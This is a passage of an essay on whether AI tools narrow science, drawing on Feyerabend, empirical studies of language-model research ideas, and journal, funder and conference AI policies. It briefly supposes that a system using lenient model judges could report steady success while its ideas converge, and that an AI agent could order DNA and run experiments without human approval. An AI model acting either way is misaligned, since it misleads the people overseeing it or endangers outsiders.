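The best-known warning that AI tools could narrow research is *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024). It compares science that relies on AI to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. The paper describes two kinds of monoculture. In a monoculture of knowing, scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools and neglect the rest. In a monoculture of knowers, they favour one standpoint because they take an AI tool to be neutral, when it reflects its developers and training data.

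Their example of the first kind predates current AI. When psychologists began running studies online, they relied more on questionnaires, which are easy to put on a website, and less on watching what people do. This could affect theories too. A psychologist who thinks people misunderstand their own motives needs to observe behaviour, and will find it harder to make her case in a field that mostly collects questionnaires.

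Messeri and Crockett also warned of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that AI tools can test. This resembles Feyerabend's point that a theory without rivals looks better supported than it is. Neither argument shows how often scientists are misled in these ways.

In the Nature study *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as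 many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

To compare the range of topics, the researchers represented each paper's title and abstract as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a field, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the furthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times for each field, and the typical distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for AI papers. The AI papers also clustered more tightly around certain problems. The narrower range appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of about 200 subfields. A topic's popularity and funding explained almost none of it, but the availability of data seemed to matter a great deal.

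Hao and colleagues conclude that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study, but the comparison does not establish this. Adding tightly clustered papers to a field does not remove the others, so the field narrows only if scientists who would have worked on neglected topics move to popular ones. The career figures suggest a motive for moving, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also come from before 2023, when scientists were using older kinds of machine learning rather than chatbots.

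The measure is also probably poor at separating rival theories. A paper arguing that bacteria cause ulcers and one arguing that they do not would use nearly the same words, so they would probably lie close together in such a space. Two papers that mention neural networks may also look alike even if one is about asteroids and the other about skin cancer, so some of the apparent narrowing of topics may reflect similar methods.

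Hao and colleagues also measured engagement among papers that cite the same earlier work, as the share of pairs linked by a citation. This share was 22 per cent lower when the earlier work had used AI. For example, ten such papers form 45 pairs, and if nine pairs were linked, a 22 per cent drop would leave about seven. This result is closer to Feyerabend's concerns than the study's others, because rival theories cannot sharpen one another, as he hoped, if their supporters ignore each other. But it is only suggestive, since a citation count does not show whether the papers disagree.

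Other large surveys have mixed results. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, used a database of 227 million works and also found that AI-based research was concentrated in fewer topics. This research was more likely than other research to rely on standard statistical models, so the new tools had not brought a general change of method. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found evidence of widening. In a sample of 1.1 million publications, almost 22 per cent of those that used AI ranked in the top tenth for novel combinations of existing knowledge, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the others, though papers without AI were slightly more likely to introduce a new phrase.

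These findings are compatible because each paper in a field can combine familiar ideas in an unusual way while the papers as a group concentrate in the same areas. A scientist who combines two accepted theories usually still accepts both.

### What models suggest when many people ask

Experiments on language models come closer to the case of the 100 laboratories, because they show what a few tools propose when used repeatedly. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 research ideas from five language models. They ran the models in several idea-generating systems, one of which used a prompt for proposals "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Each idea started from five related papers, and most of the systems could also search for more.

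The models' ideas were 7.5 per cent less spread out than human papers in the same research areas. They also stayed closer to the five starting papers than later human work that cited those papers did. GPT-5.4, the most capable model in the test, produced the least varied ideas.

Part of this gap probably comes from the study's design. An idea that mixes five papers will tend to lie between them, so a collection of such ideas will be less spread out than the papers themselves. The later human papers needed to cite only one of the five, so their authors could start from somewhere else. A fairer test would give people the same five papers and ask them for an idea on the spot.

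Tang and Yang also found that only 10.5 per cent of the ideas included a question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4 per cent introduced a new method. They take this as a sign that the systems elaborate on existing work. It is weaker evidence about rival theories, because a rival often gives a new answer to an old question. Copernicus and Ptolemy, for example, were both trying to explain how the planets move.

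The type of change an idea proposes is more informative. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences and identified the four to eight earlier papers that had led to each one. They gave the titles and summaries of those earlier papers to nine language models and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified the human and machine ideas. For two of the models, they also reduced each idea to one sentence and counted the main verbs.

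| Feature of the idea | Human papers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Its motive is to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Its main contribution is a synthesis | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Its main verb is "integrate" (two models) | 2.35% | 34.2% |
| Its main verb is "replace" (two models) | 9.13% | 0.92% |

The models mostly combined existing pieces of work, and people were about ten times as likely as the models to discard a piece. This difference matters when theories conflict. A researcher who prefers to combine ideas could reconcile phlogiston with the weight that metals gain when they burn by assuming that phlogiston has negative weight, as some chemists suggested, whereas the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier discarded phlogiston altogether.

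The comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The models were told to look for gaps across the papers, which invites proposals to connect them, although Chen and colleagues found the same preference when they changed the wording. The human ideas had also survived months of work and selection by a journal or conference, while the models answered once. Many of the human replacements were probably modest, such as exchanging one part of an algorithm for another, so 9 per cent is not an estimate of how often scientists propose rival theories.

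The largest test with working scientists had less one-sided results. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the unsolved puzzle from each of 121,640 recent preprints, hid the authors' hypotheses, and had 26 language models propose some. They invited the authors to rate the suggestions, and 6,749 took part. Ordinary chat models gave similar answers to one another, but models that reason at length before answering produced hypotheses as varied as the human authors'.

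All 26 models shared one gap, which was that they almost never proposed that an expected effect would be absent. The researchers counted only cases in which a scientist actually predicts finding no effect, not the formal "null hypothesis" that every statistical test includes. Special relativity contains a famous prediction of this kind, that the earth's motion makes no difference to the measured speed of light. People rarely make such predictions either, and they appeared in only 0.8 per cent of the papers. But in 90.6 per cent of those cases, none of the models made one.

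This is the closest these experiments come to measuring counterinduction, because a scientist who predicts no effect contradicts what her colleagues expect. Bao and colleagues suspect that the models learned the habit from the literature, in which positive findings are much easier to publish. If so, the models amplify a human bias. They also found that after ChatGPT's release in 2022, the share of papers without any statement of a null rose and the spread of published work shrank. Many other things changed in those years, including the pandemic's effect on research, so the timing is weak evidence that chatbots were responsible.

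The two studies seem to conflict on whether reasoning makes models' ideas more varied, but they measured variety differently. When Chen and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of two models, the ideas became more uniform, and in one model the share that aimed to connect separate lines of work rose from 49.7 to 71.1 per cent. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models were more varied. Bao's team measured how far apart the hypotheses were in subject matter, while Chen's counted the types of move. A model that proposed combining a different pair of theories every time would look varied by Bao's measure and monotonous by Chen's. Chen's measure is more relevant to Feyerabend's argument, though the result comes from only two models and stronger ones have since appeared.

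### Oliveira on the loss of abundance

The Brazilian philosopher Deivide Oliveira makes a much broader claim about narrowing, based directly on Feyerabend. In *Conquest of Abundance*, which he left unfinished at his death, Feyerabend argued that the world is far richer than any single account of it, and asked how views that "reduce abundance and devalue human existence" become so powerful. In *Farewell to Abundance?*, Oliveira (2025) argues that AI is now such a power. He thinks it forces human life into categories that algorithms can process, until people mistake the simplified version for the whole of reality.

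Oliveira's most useful argument, taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that a company can get better at predicting what people will click on either by building a better model of their tastes or by making their tastes more predictable. Russell warned that the software that selects social media posts does the latter. Similarly, a laboratory could raise the success rate of its AI tools by improving them or by dropping the questions they handle badly. Hao and colleagues' finding that research using AI concentrates where data are plentiful is consistent with the second possibility, though Oliveira writes about culture in general and does not discuss the finding.

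He then claims that AI reduces people's capacity to think, relying on one experiment. Nataliya Kosmyna and her colleagues asked volunteers to write essays while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Eighteen people used a language model and another eighteen used no tools. The researchers scored how strongly parts of the brain were communicating in several frequency bands. Those without tools scored higher in three bands, by 79 to 42 in alpha, 78 to 31 in delta and 65 to 29 in theta. Those using the language model scored higher, by 58 to 49, in the beta band, which Oliveira links to focused attention.

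This is too little to support a claim about human thought. With eighteen people in each group, a simple comparison is likely to detect a difference only if it is nearly as large as one standard deviation, and estimates from such small groups are unstable. The study had also not been peer reviewed when Oliveira wrote. More importantly, lower activity during a task shows that people were doing less of the work, as one would expect when a machine writes much of the essay. To show a lasting loss of ability, researchers would have to take the tool away and find that regular users performed worse than they had before they started using it. Oliveira accepts that the data are not definitive and that language models do not necessarily make people "dumber", but he still writes that they diminish several mental capacities.

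The essays themselves are better evidence for his theme. Those written with the model were more alike within each topic than those written without it, and teachers who did not know how the essays had been written called some of the model-assisted ones "soulless". But the writers were answering examination questions rather than proposing theories, and two scientists who describe their work in similar prose may still hold incompatible theories about ulcers.

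### Whether statistical generation produces rivals

The most optimistic reading of Feyerabend is in *The Denario project*, a paper by the builders of a system of language models that carries out research and writes papers. It suggests that language models "may be the ultimate Feyerabendian agents" because they follow no consistent method, nobody fully understands how they work, and they generate ideas by chance and from patterns in text, without logic or controlled experiments. On this view, they could revive forgotten ideas and find analogies that specialists miss.

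The argument has a gap, because generating ideas by chance does not break any rule that Feyerabend attacked. Popper did not object to scientists getting ideas from dreams or dice. His rules and the consistency condition both concern what scientists do with a theory once they have it. A hypothesis that a model generates by chance may still agree with everything in the textbooks, and the experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that it usually does.

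The point about understanding is stronger. Galileo relied on the telescope before anyone could properly explain it, and a scientist who relies on a model she cannot explain takes a similar risk. But Galileo used the telescope to support a theory most astronomers rejected. A poorly understood instrument that mostly returns the accepted view gives that view more support and makes its errors harder to trace.

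*The Denario project* describes the opposite danger, that agents trained on the same texts might lead to "total scientific monism", the single method and outlook that Feyerabend feared. It also reports that Denario had difficulty proposing new research questions. Both the hope and the fear about what such systems might do to science are speculation, but Denario's difficulty fits the fear better.

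A better argument for widening is that AI tools make unlikely ideas quick and cheap to explore. Denario produces a paper in about half an hour for about four dollars, and specialists judged the results to be at the level of a good undergraduate or a beginning graduate student. Its builders think such systems are well suited to risky ideas that a researcher would not spend months on. This bears on the hardest objection to Feyerabend's principle of tenacity, that there are far more abandoned theories than laboratories to work on them. A scientist who suspected in 1960 that bacteria cause ulcers would have had to risk years of work on the idea. With an AI assistant, she could have had the best case for it, a plan for testing it and a list of the weaknesses in Palmer's study in a morning. Language models are trained on text about many abandoned theories, and can discuss them with anyone who asks.

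An economic model gives some reason to think that narrowing may be temporary. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by the economist Joshua Gans, who treats AI as a tool for filling the gaps between known results. In his model, a weak or moderately powerful tool makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more of it, but once the tool is powerful enough, they turn to more novel research. Whether current systems have passed that threshold in any field is an empirical question. Research far from existing knowledge also need not contradict that knowledge.

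Making hypotheses easier to produce solves only the first part of the problem, however. Physicists spent decades improving the kinetic theory, and Einstein derived a prediction from it that researchers could check with a microscope, before it challenged thermodynamics. A thousand papers, each on a different odd hypothesis, would not have done this. Developing a theory requires each piece of work to address the objections left by the one before. The agents that tried to answer the questions of two unpublished papers instead dropped their first hypotheses within hours.

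Builders could change this by assigning one group of agents to the accepted theory and another to a rival, and forbidding the second group to give up for a year. King similarly writes that diversity "should be designed deliberately", using different assumptions, data and ways of searching, because several models trained on similar texts may repeat the same consensus and errors. An agent told to defend a rival theory is not committed to it as Galileo was to the moving earth, but it may still find flaws in the accepted theory, just as a barrister paid to defend a client can find flaws in the prosecution's case. The unusual ideas would then come mainly from the builders' decision to fund them, rather than from the randomness of the models.

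A rival theory also needs people who take it seriously. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists were more willing to pursue a machine's hypothesis if it resembled their own, and they cared more about whether it was likely to be true than whether it was new. Senior scientists were less willing than others to pursue any of the machine's hypotheses, even when they rated them as highly as others did. Scientists may act differently from their survey answers once an idea starts to work, but the results suggest that a rival theory from a machine would at first have little support among the senior scientists who control most laboratories.

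Automated judges would not make up for this. When Bao and colleagues asked language models to rate hypotheses, the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale and seldom rejected a weak idea. They also rated machine-made hypotheses as more novel than human authors' hypotheses, with one judge giving them averages of 6.67 and 4.36 respectively on a nine-point scale. A system that used such a judge to pick bold ideas could report steady success while its ideas became more and more alike.

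People did take up and develop the machine-made algorithm that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, but it came with a proof, so nobody had to defend it for years against the evidence. The theories Feyerabend worried about have no such proof when they are new.

### Counting rival theories

In the evidence so far, research that uses AI covers somewhat fewer topics, and language models combine ideas more often than they replace them. Neither finding shows whether scientists who use these tools end up with fewer incompatible theories, because the first is about topics and the second about single proposals that nobody went on to develop.

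*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, explains that the usual tests of novelty cannot show whether AI tools narrow or widen the range of theories. The tests score one idea at a time, so every idea can score highly even as the overall range narrows. The survey also reports that when researchers carried out AI-generated proposals rated highly novel, the advantage did not last. A useful measurement would have to cover a whole field over many years.

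A study could begin by asking specialists who do not know which groups use AI to list the theories under discussion for an open question, such as the cause of a disease. They would count two theories as rivals only if a scientist could not consistently accept both. They would then count the work that develops each theory, for example by deriving a new prediction or answering an objection, but not papers that merely mention it.

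The result can be expressed as an effective number of theories:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Here p₁ is the first theory's share of the work, p₂ is the second's, and so on. If three theories have equal shares, the effective number is 3. If they have 50, 30 and 20 per cent, it is about 2.6. If one has 90 per cent and the others have 5 per cent each, it falls to about 1.2, because nearly all the work is on one theory.

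A funder could test whether AI makes the difference by giving randomly chosen research groups a system for generating and developing ideas, then comparing them with the other groups after five or ten years. If the groups with AI had a lower effective number of theories while studying as many topics as before, their range of theories would have narrowed in the sense that concerned Feyerabend, and the studies of topics would have missed it. If they had a higher effective number, and the additional theories were still attracting work at the end, the hope of Denario's builders would have real support.

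A lower number is not always bad, since scientists are supposed to drop theories that fail. The specialists would therefore have to record why each theory lost its supporters. It is normal for a theory to lose support after a severe test, but a theory that no model suggested and nobody examined is the kind of loss Feyerabend described. The specialists should also record whether work on a rival turned up evidence against the accepted theory, because that is the benefit he expected from rival theories.

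The main obstacle to testing this is time. The bacterial theory of ulcers, for example, took more than a century to win acceptance. A ten-year trial could show whether scientists with AI tools keep pursuing a theory like that, though probably not whether the theory is right.

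## Who should decide how AI is used in science

A trial that gives AI to some research groups and withholds it from others affects public money and people's careers, so someone must have the authority to order it. Universities, journals and governments already make smaller decisions of this kind, such as whether a scientist may have a language model write her grant application. Feyerabend thought that scientists alone should not settle questions about how research is done, and he based this view on his argument against method.

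### From method to politics

In the introduction he wrote for Chinese readers, Feyerabend argued roughly as follows:

1. No procedure guarantees success in research, so people can judge a project only after scientists have finished it.
2. Nobody therefore has a special way of weighing a project's promise in advance. Scientists are no better off than anyone else and "only know more details".
3. The public can therefore join in the decision without disturbing any reliable route to success, because no such route exists.
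4. People should have a say in decisions that affect them, and much research affects the public.
5. The public should therefore help to decide about such research.

He added that taking part is the best scientific education people can get. He also thought a funder could not turn a project down merely by calling its procedure unscientific, because the successful sciences have no common procedure. In the 1987 preface he called for a separation of state and science, like that of state and church. Schools would teach science as one view among many, and nobody would impose its benefits on people who did not want them. But he counted scientists among the minorities that a democracy has to protect.

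Feyerabend gave further reasons in a short manuscript, probably from the early 1990s. Shaw, Elliott and Oliveira print it with a commentary in *On Feyerabend's "On the Responsibility of Scientists"*. He wrote that experts rarely agree on difficult matters, so "science knows best" soon turns into "our scientists know best", and that choosing between experts is a political problem, which jury trials solved long ago on a small scale. He also complained that scientists crowd into whatever field is doing well, though society may have more need of the fields they leave. After the discovery of the structure of DNA, he said, every young biologist wanted to be a molecular biologist, because that was where the prizes and the good jobs were.

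### What experts know

The second step is the weak point. A doctor cannot guarantee that a patient will recover, but she can judge better than the patient's neighbours which treatment is likely to help. Knowing more details helps whenever some of them are relevant to success. A chemist may see at once that a proposed drug resembles one that damaged people's livers, which a juror will not know unless somebody tells him.

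The size of the advantage in judging research proposals is partly an empirical question. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of medical research. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications. But NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers might still have been able to tell them from poor ones. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 projects that NIH had funded and found that those with better review scores later received more citations. Citations partly measure what other experts like, so this is not independent proof that the reviewers judged well. Together, the two studies support the conclusion that experts have some ability to judge proposals but little ability to rank the good ones, so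 Feyerabend's second step is roughly true of the ranking. This conclusion is narrower than that of the philosopher Jamie Shaw, who takes the research on peer review to show that reviewers are unreliable even at telling promising proposals from far-fetched ones.

Brown, in *Against Expertise*, considers two other objections. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, held that scientists learn through long practice to sense what is plausible and cannot fully put this sense into words. He therefore defended the scientists who dismissed, without investigation, Immanuel Velikovsky's *Worlds in Collision* (1950), a book about upheavals of the solar system in historical times. The French sociologist Bruno Latour pointed out that disputing a laboratory result usually requires a laboratory. Both points limit what a layperson can check. Brown reports Ian James Kidd's reply that the public must then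 decide whether scientists have earned its trust. Feyerabend thought they often had not. His example was a 1975 statement against astrology by 186 scientists, many of whom knew nothing about the subject.

Feyerabend's favourite evidence for lay judgement was the courtroom, where a lawyer with no scientific training can expose the gaps in an expert's testimony. But the lawyer has often had help from another expert, and the judge decides what the jury hears. The courts Feyerabend admired also rely on rules of thumb about method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable scientific testimony from juries, and suggested asking whether anyone can test the claim, how often the technique gives wrong results and whether other scientists have reviewed the work. The court quoted Popper, and said its list was not a definitive checklist.

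Feyerabend had one argument that does not depend on the public's competence. He thought people learn to govern themselves by making decisions, so they should take part "even if it should lower the success rate of the decisions". This is persuasive when the people who decide are also the ones harmed by a mistake, but much less so when the harm falls on a sick minority. Feyerabend also did not want a sudden change. Brown points to a passage in *Science in a Free Society* where Feyerabend wrote that many people were not yet ready for a free society and would have to grow into it through citizens' initiatives.

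### Who wins a free-for-all

The Australian philosopher John Wilkins (2007), in *How not to Feyerabend*, objected that removing the authority of science does not leave everyone equal. Tobacco companies paid for research that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and oil companies later did the same for climate change. Well-funded religious groups campaigned to have schools "teach the controversy" about evolution, although biologists had no such controversy. Feyerabend believed people could assess the information for themselves once it was available. Wilkins answered that many people cannot tell research from imitations of it, and that governments and companies exploit this.

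Wilkins goes too far in saying that Feyerabend's agenda has led to a loss of freedom. American tobacco companies began their campaign in the 1950s, two decades before *Against Method*. But Feyerabend's proposal contains no protection against such campaigns. A jury that hears both sides learns little if one side has paid for most of the studies. Journals and regulators limit this advantage by requiring researchers to register trials in advance and declare who paid for them. Wilkins himself held that science has rules of thumb but no guarantees, and that it should answer to the whole community.

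AI seems to strengthen his objection, because a company with enough computing power could produce more studies, and more comments on proposed laws, than its critics could read.

### Separation or control

Feyerabend wanted science to be as separate from the state as a church is, which implies that the state should leave it alone. He also wanted the public to control science, which is hard to reconcile with that separation. He supported the Bauman amendment, an American proposal to give Congress more oversight of the National Science Foundation's grants. *Feyerabend's Monster and the Critique of Scientism* (2025), a Cambridge dissertation, finds both a libertarian tendency in his politics, towards a neutral state that tolerates every group, and a social-democratic one, towards people working together for a common good.

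Brown suggests that Feyerabend could have meant supervision in a weaker sense, in which citizens monitor research without directing it. He says a society must still choose whether to leave scientists free but give their advice no special weight, or to keep giving it special weight and make scientists answer to the public. Brown prefers a compromise in which specialists keep considerable freedom in basic research, but experts, officials and the people affected together examine any result the government wants to act on. He admits that this is only a sketch, but it has the merit of giving the public the most influence over the research that affects it most.

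Kidd's *Feyerabend, Science and Scientism* gives a reason to doubt that the separation of science and state follows from the case against method. Kidd reads Feyerabend as opposing scientism, an exaggerated view of what science is and can do, rather than science itself. If no single method explains the success of the sciences, nobody can defend their authority by appealing to one, but there may be other reasons to trust them. A vaccine that has prevented deaths in a large trial deserves trust because of the trial, whatever philosophers conclude about method. Kidd thinks Feyerabend's criticism of mistaken ideas about science holds up well, but that his criticism of modern scientific culture holds up much less well because Feyerabend ignored most of the philosophers who had written about it.

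Bschir and Simon Lohse have applied Feyerabend's pluralism to the advice that governments received during the COVID-19 pandemic. They recommend variety at three levels. Epidemiologists should use several kinds of model. Governments should also consult other disciplines, for example by asking social scientists about the effects of closing schools. People outside science should help to design measures and spot unintended harm. These recommendations don't require a separation of science and state. They also leave open what a minister should do when advisers disagree and a decision is urgent.

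Shaw recommends allocating research funding by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation and other funders have already done this for some grants, and according to *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018) they hoped to encourage novel ideas. If reviewers cannot rank the good proposals, funders who draw lots are at least honest about it. Carole Lee, Sheridan Grant and Elena Erosheva objected that funders usually have reviewers sort the applications first, and that most of the bias enters at that stage. Shaw answers that funders could skip the sorting or give some applications a better chance than others. He concedes that bias will still enter when someone decides which topics a funder covers, so he would add grants reserved for scientists whom other schemes leave out. In *The high priests of science are holding it hostage*, he argues for a "radically egalitarian"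 way of funding scientists. A lottery would achieve only half of what Feyerabend wanted, because it takes power away from experts without giving it to the public.

### Four policies on AI

Feyerabend, Popper and Laudan did not discuss the policies that institutions now apply to AI in research, so any account of what a follower of each would say about those policies is an inference. Laudan represents those who defend rules of thumb.

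Since 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. A Feyerabendian would have little objection, since the rule leaves scientists free to reach a result however they like. For example, a machine found the algorithm that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, but two people signed the paper. A Popperian would say that an author's name doesn't affect whether a claim survives its tests, but would want somebody to answer criticism. A defender of rules of thumb would check whether the people who sign such papers catch the errors in them.

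NIH has a stricter policy for grants. According to its *Apply Responsibly* (2025), the agency does not consider applications that AI has substantially developed, because it does not regard them as the applicants' original ideas. It also accepts at most six applications a year from each investigator and forbids reviewers to use AI for their critiques. Emory University's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* lists the aims as fairness, originality and less strain on the agency. Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH to reject research applications written by AI* reports that AI had allowed some investigators to file more than 40 applications in one round. NIH still permits limited help from AI. The University of California, San Francisco's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* says that investigators there have to certify that the ideas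 are their own.

A Popperian and a Feyerabendian would both object to NIH's ban on AI-developed applications because it judges ideas by their origin. Popper wrote that "every source, every suggestion, is welcome" if it is open to criticism, and Feyerabend approved of Copernicus's debt to the Pythagoreans. But a Feyerabendian could also defend the ban. Language models tend to combine ideas where people sometimes replace them, so a thousand applications from a few models might contain fewer rival theories than a hundred from people. A defender of rules of thumb would judge the two parts of the policy separately. The cap on applications plainly reduces reviewers' work, but it is less clear that the ban improves research. NIH could test this by admitting AI-developed applications to one programme, hiding their origin from the reviewers and comparing the results.

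The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has two policies for its reviewers. Policy A forbids them to use language models. Policy B lets them use a model to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to ask about the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that some researchers saw such tools as a way to improve peer review and others as a grave danger. ICML announced in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that it had rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of the total, because 398 reviewers connected with them had used language models in ways they had agreed not to. It cited the integrity of peer review and people's trust in it. *AI's latest casualty*, a forum post about the case, adds that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgement to a person who answers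 for it.

A Popperian would find Policy B odd, because it forbids reviewers to ask a model what is wrong with a paper. A mistake in a proof is a mistake whoever finds it, and a reviewer can check what the model found and take responsibility for reporting it. A Feyerabendian would like ICML's decision to try two policies at once, though ICML bars the area chairs who oversee the reviewers from using generative AI in any form. A defender of rules of thumb would ask which policy leads to better reviews. Another machine learning conference, ICLR, ran a randomised trial in 2025 in which a model commented on reviewers' drafts, and 27 per cent of those who received comments revised their reviews. The trial shows that reviewers found some of the comments useful, but not that the conference accepted better papers as a result.

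Governments also promote AI in science. In November 2025 the US government launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is building a shared platform of data, computers and AI models. The mission aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. A Feyerabendian would compare it to the rush into molecular biology and ask which fields will lose money and students. A Popperian would want the organisers to say now what result in 2035 would count as failure. A defender of rules of thumb would spend most on problems with checkable answers, where AI already has a good record, and less on open-ended research.

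Scientists and officials chose all four policies. ICML surveyed its reviewers first, though only 74 of the 500 it asked replied. Under Brown's compromise, this is acceptable for a conference because its reviewing mainly affects researchers. Patients and taxpayers have a stronger claim to be heard about NIH's grants and the Genesis Mission. According to an article in Issues in Science and Technology (2026), hardly anyone has evaluated research funding by its benefits to the public, such as better health. Without such evaluations, citizens who took part would have little evidence to guide them.

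### Neither banned nor compulsory

Feyerabend's argument counts equally against banning AI methods and against requiring them, although he never applied it to either. A ban on machine-made hypotheses, on the grounds that real science starts from a human idea, is a methodological rule, and the 3SUM result is already an exception to it. Those who want every laboratory to use AI because it has succeeded elsewhere are reasoning like the people who wanted to quantify human behaviour because physics had succeeded.

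A requirement to use AI can be implicit. If the main funders in a field give grants only to projects that use AI, a biologist who studies apes by watching them has to add an AI model she does not need or go without funding. Feyerabend's defence of scientists as a minority would apply to her and equally to a colleague who wants an AI agent to plan all her own experiments.

But the argument works only against rules that people defend as good method. Under Policy B, reviewers may give a paper only to AI tools that do not train on it and limit how long they keep it. These conditions protect the authors' unpublished ideas, and no discovery by a rule-breaking scientist would count against them. A Feyerabendian therefore has to consider the reason for a restriction before objecting to it. The stated reason may be a pretext. For example, an editor who dislikes AI could cite the workload. One way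 to check is to ask whether the restriction would also apply to a person who did the same thing without AI.

### A flood of cheap papers

ICML describes growing concern about the many submissions that burden reviewers without necessarily advancing the field, and thinks generative AI has made the problem worse. It particularly targets "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers by one author with small variations on the same theme. It now treats an author's other submissions to the conference as prior work, so that each variation is harder to present as new.

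A large increase in the number of papers may not serve Feyerabend's call for more theories, because a new theory needs readers who will study it carefully. Suppose that reviewers have 3,000 hours for 1,000 papers, or three hours per paper. If AI raises the number of papers to 6,000, each gets half an hour. That may be enough to recognise competent work of a familiar kind, but a reviewer will probably need longer to see any merit in a strange idea. The increase would then do most harm to papers with strange ideas, which are the ones Feyerabend cared about.

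Lotteries do not solve this problem. Suppose 100 laboratories each enter one application in a draw for a single grant, and another uses AI to enter 40. That laboratory has a 29 per cent chance of winning (40/140), while each of the others has less than 1 per cent. Wilkins warned about this free-for-all. With NIH's limit of six applications, the chance of the laboratory using AI would fall to about 6 per cent (6/106), and with a limit of one it would equal everyone else's.

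A cap of this kind passes the test for pretexts, because it also stops a person who writes 40 applications by hand. It can harm pluralism, since a scientist with only six attempts may use them all on safe projects. A funder could reduce that harm by allowing a seventh application for an idea that contradicts an accepted theory.

ICML's penalty is harder to defend. *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject all the papers of a reviewer who breaks its rules on language models, "regardless of the merit of the submission". The conference then loses whatever was good in those papers, and co-authors who broke no rule may suffer too. The reviewers had agreed to the rules, and many would ignore them without some penalty, but barring offenders from submitting the following year would punish them without throwing away work that they and others have already done.

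### Research that could harm outsiders

Feyerabend wanted limits on dangerous research. In the manuscript on responsibility, he imagined a scientist whose discovery is the last missing piece of a military programme to conquer the world. He argued that this scientist is too close to the "battleline" to ignore what others will do with the result. He called it childish to reply that someone else would publish the discovery anyway, because others might overlook part of it, and because even if someone else would publish it, that is no reason to hurry people into disaster. He also did not trust scientists to police themselves, because he thought them "a competitive and greedy lot".

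None of this contradicts *Against Method*. The book is about what helps research advance, and a limit on research can be right even if it prevents an advance. Shaw and colleagues mention research on viruses that could cause a pandemic. An experiment to make such a virus spread more easily might follow every rule Popper recommended. It is still objectionable because people who never agreed to the risk could die if the virus escaped, whether a person or an AI system designed the experiment. But an AI tool that helps thousands more people design such a virus does increase the danger.

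Feyerabend's comparison of scientists to architects does not help here, because the people who would be hurt if the building fell have not agreed to take that risk. If research is as unpredictable as Feyerabend said, that is a reason for more caution in these cases.

Experts' detailed knowledge matters a great deal in such decisions. Perhaps only a virologist would notice that a small change could let a virus travel through the air. But the people exposed to the risk have as good a claim as she has to decide how much risk a possible vaccine is worth. A jury could hear the virologist and then decide, as Feyerabend proposed. In an open hearing, however, a witness may have to explain how to do an experiment in order to show why it is dangerous, a problem Feyerabend did not discuss. The jury might therefore have to sit in private, which would give up some of the public education he hoped for.

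A research method can itself be dangerous. An AI agent that can order DNA and run experiments without human approval could make something harmful before anyone noticed. Requiring approval would restrict how scientists work, but its purpose would be to protect people from injury. A laboratory that handles only harmless materials could reasonably be exempt.

Feyerabend's own idea of harm was much wider. He thought theoretical knowledge could itself be dangerous, because people who take mechanics for the whole truth about the world may lose their reverence for nature and come to see one another as machines. He also wrote that the Church had "the right social intention" when it restricted Galileo, since it wanted to protect people from specialists. But if a disturbing idea counts as a harm, an authority can suppress almost any new theory, including the one Feyerabend most admired Galileo for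 defending. The cardinals sincerely believed souls were at stake. A limit based on safety therefore has to name an injury that people of different beliefs can recognise, such as infection or poisoning.
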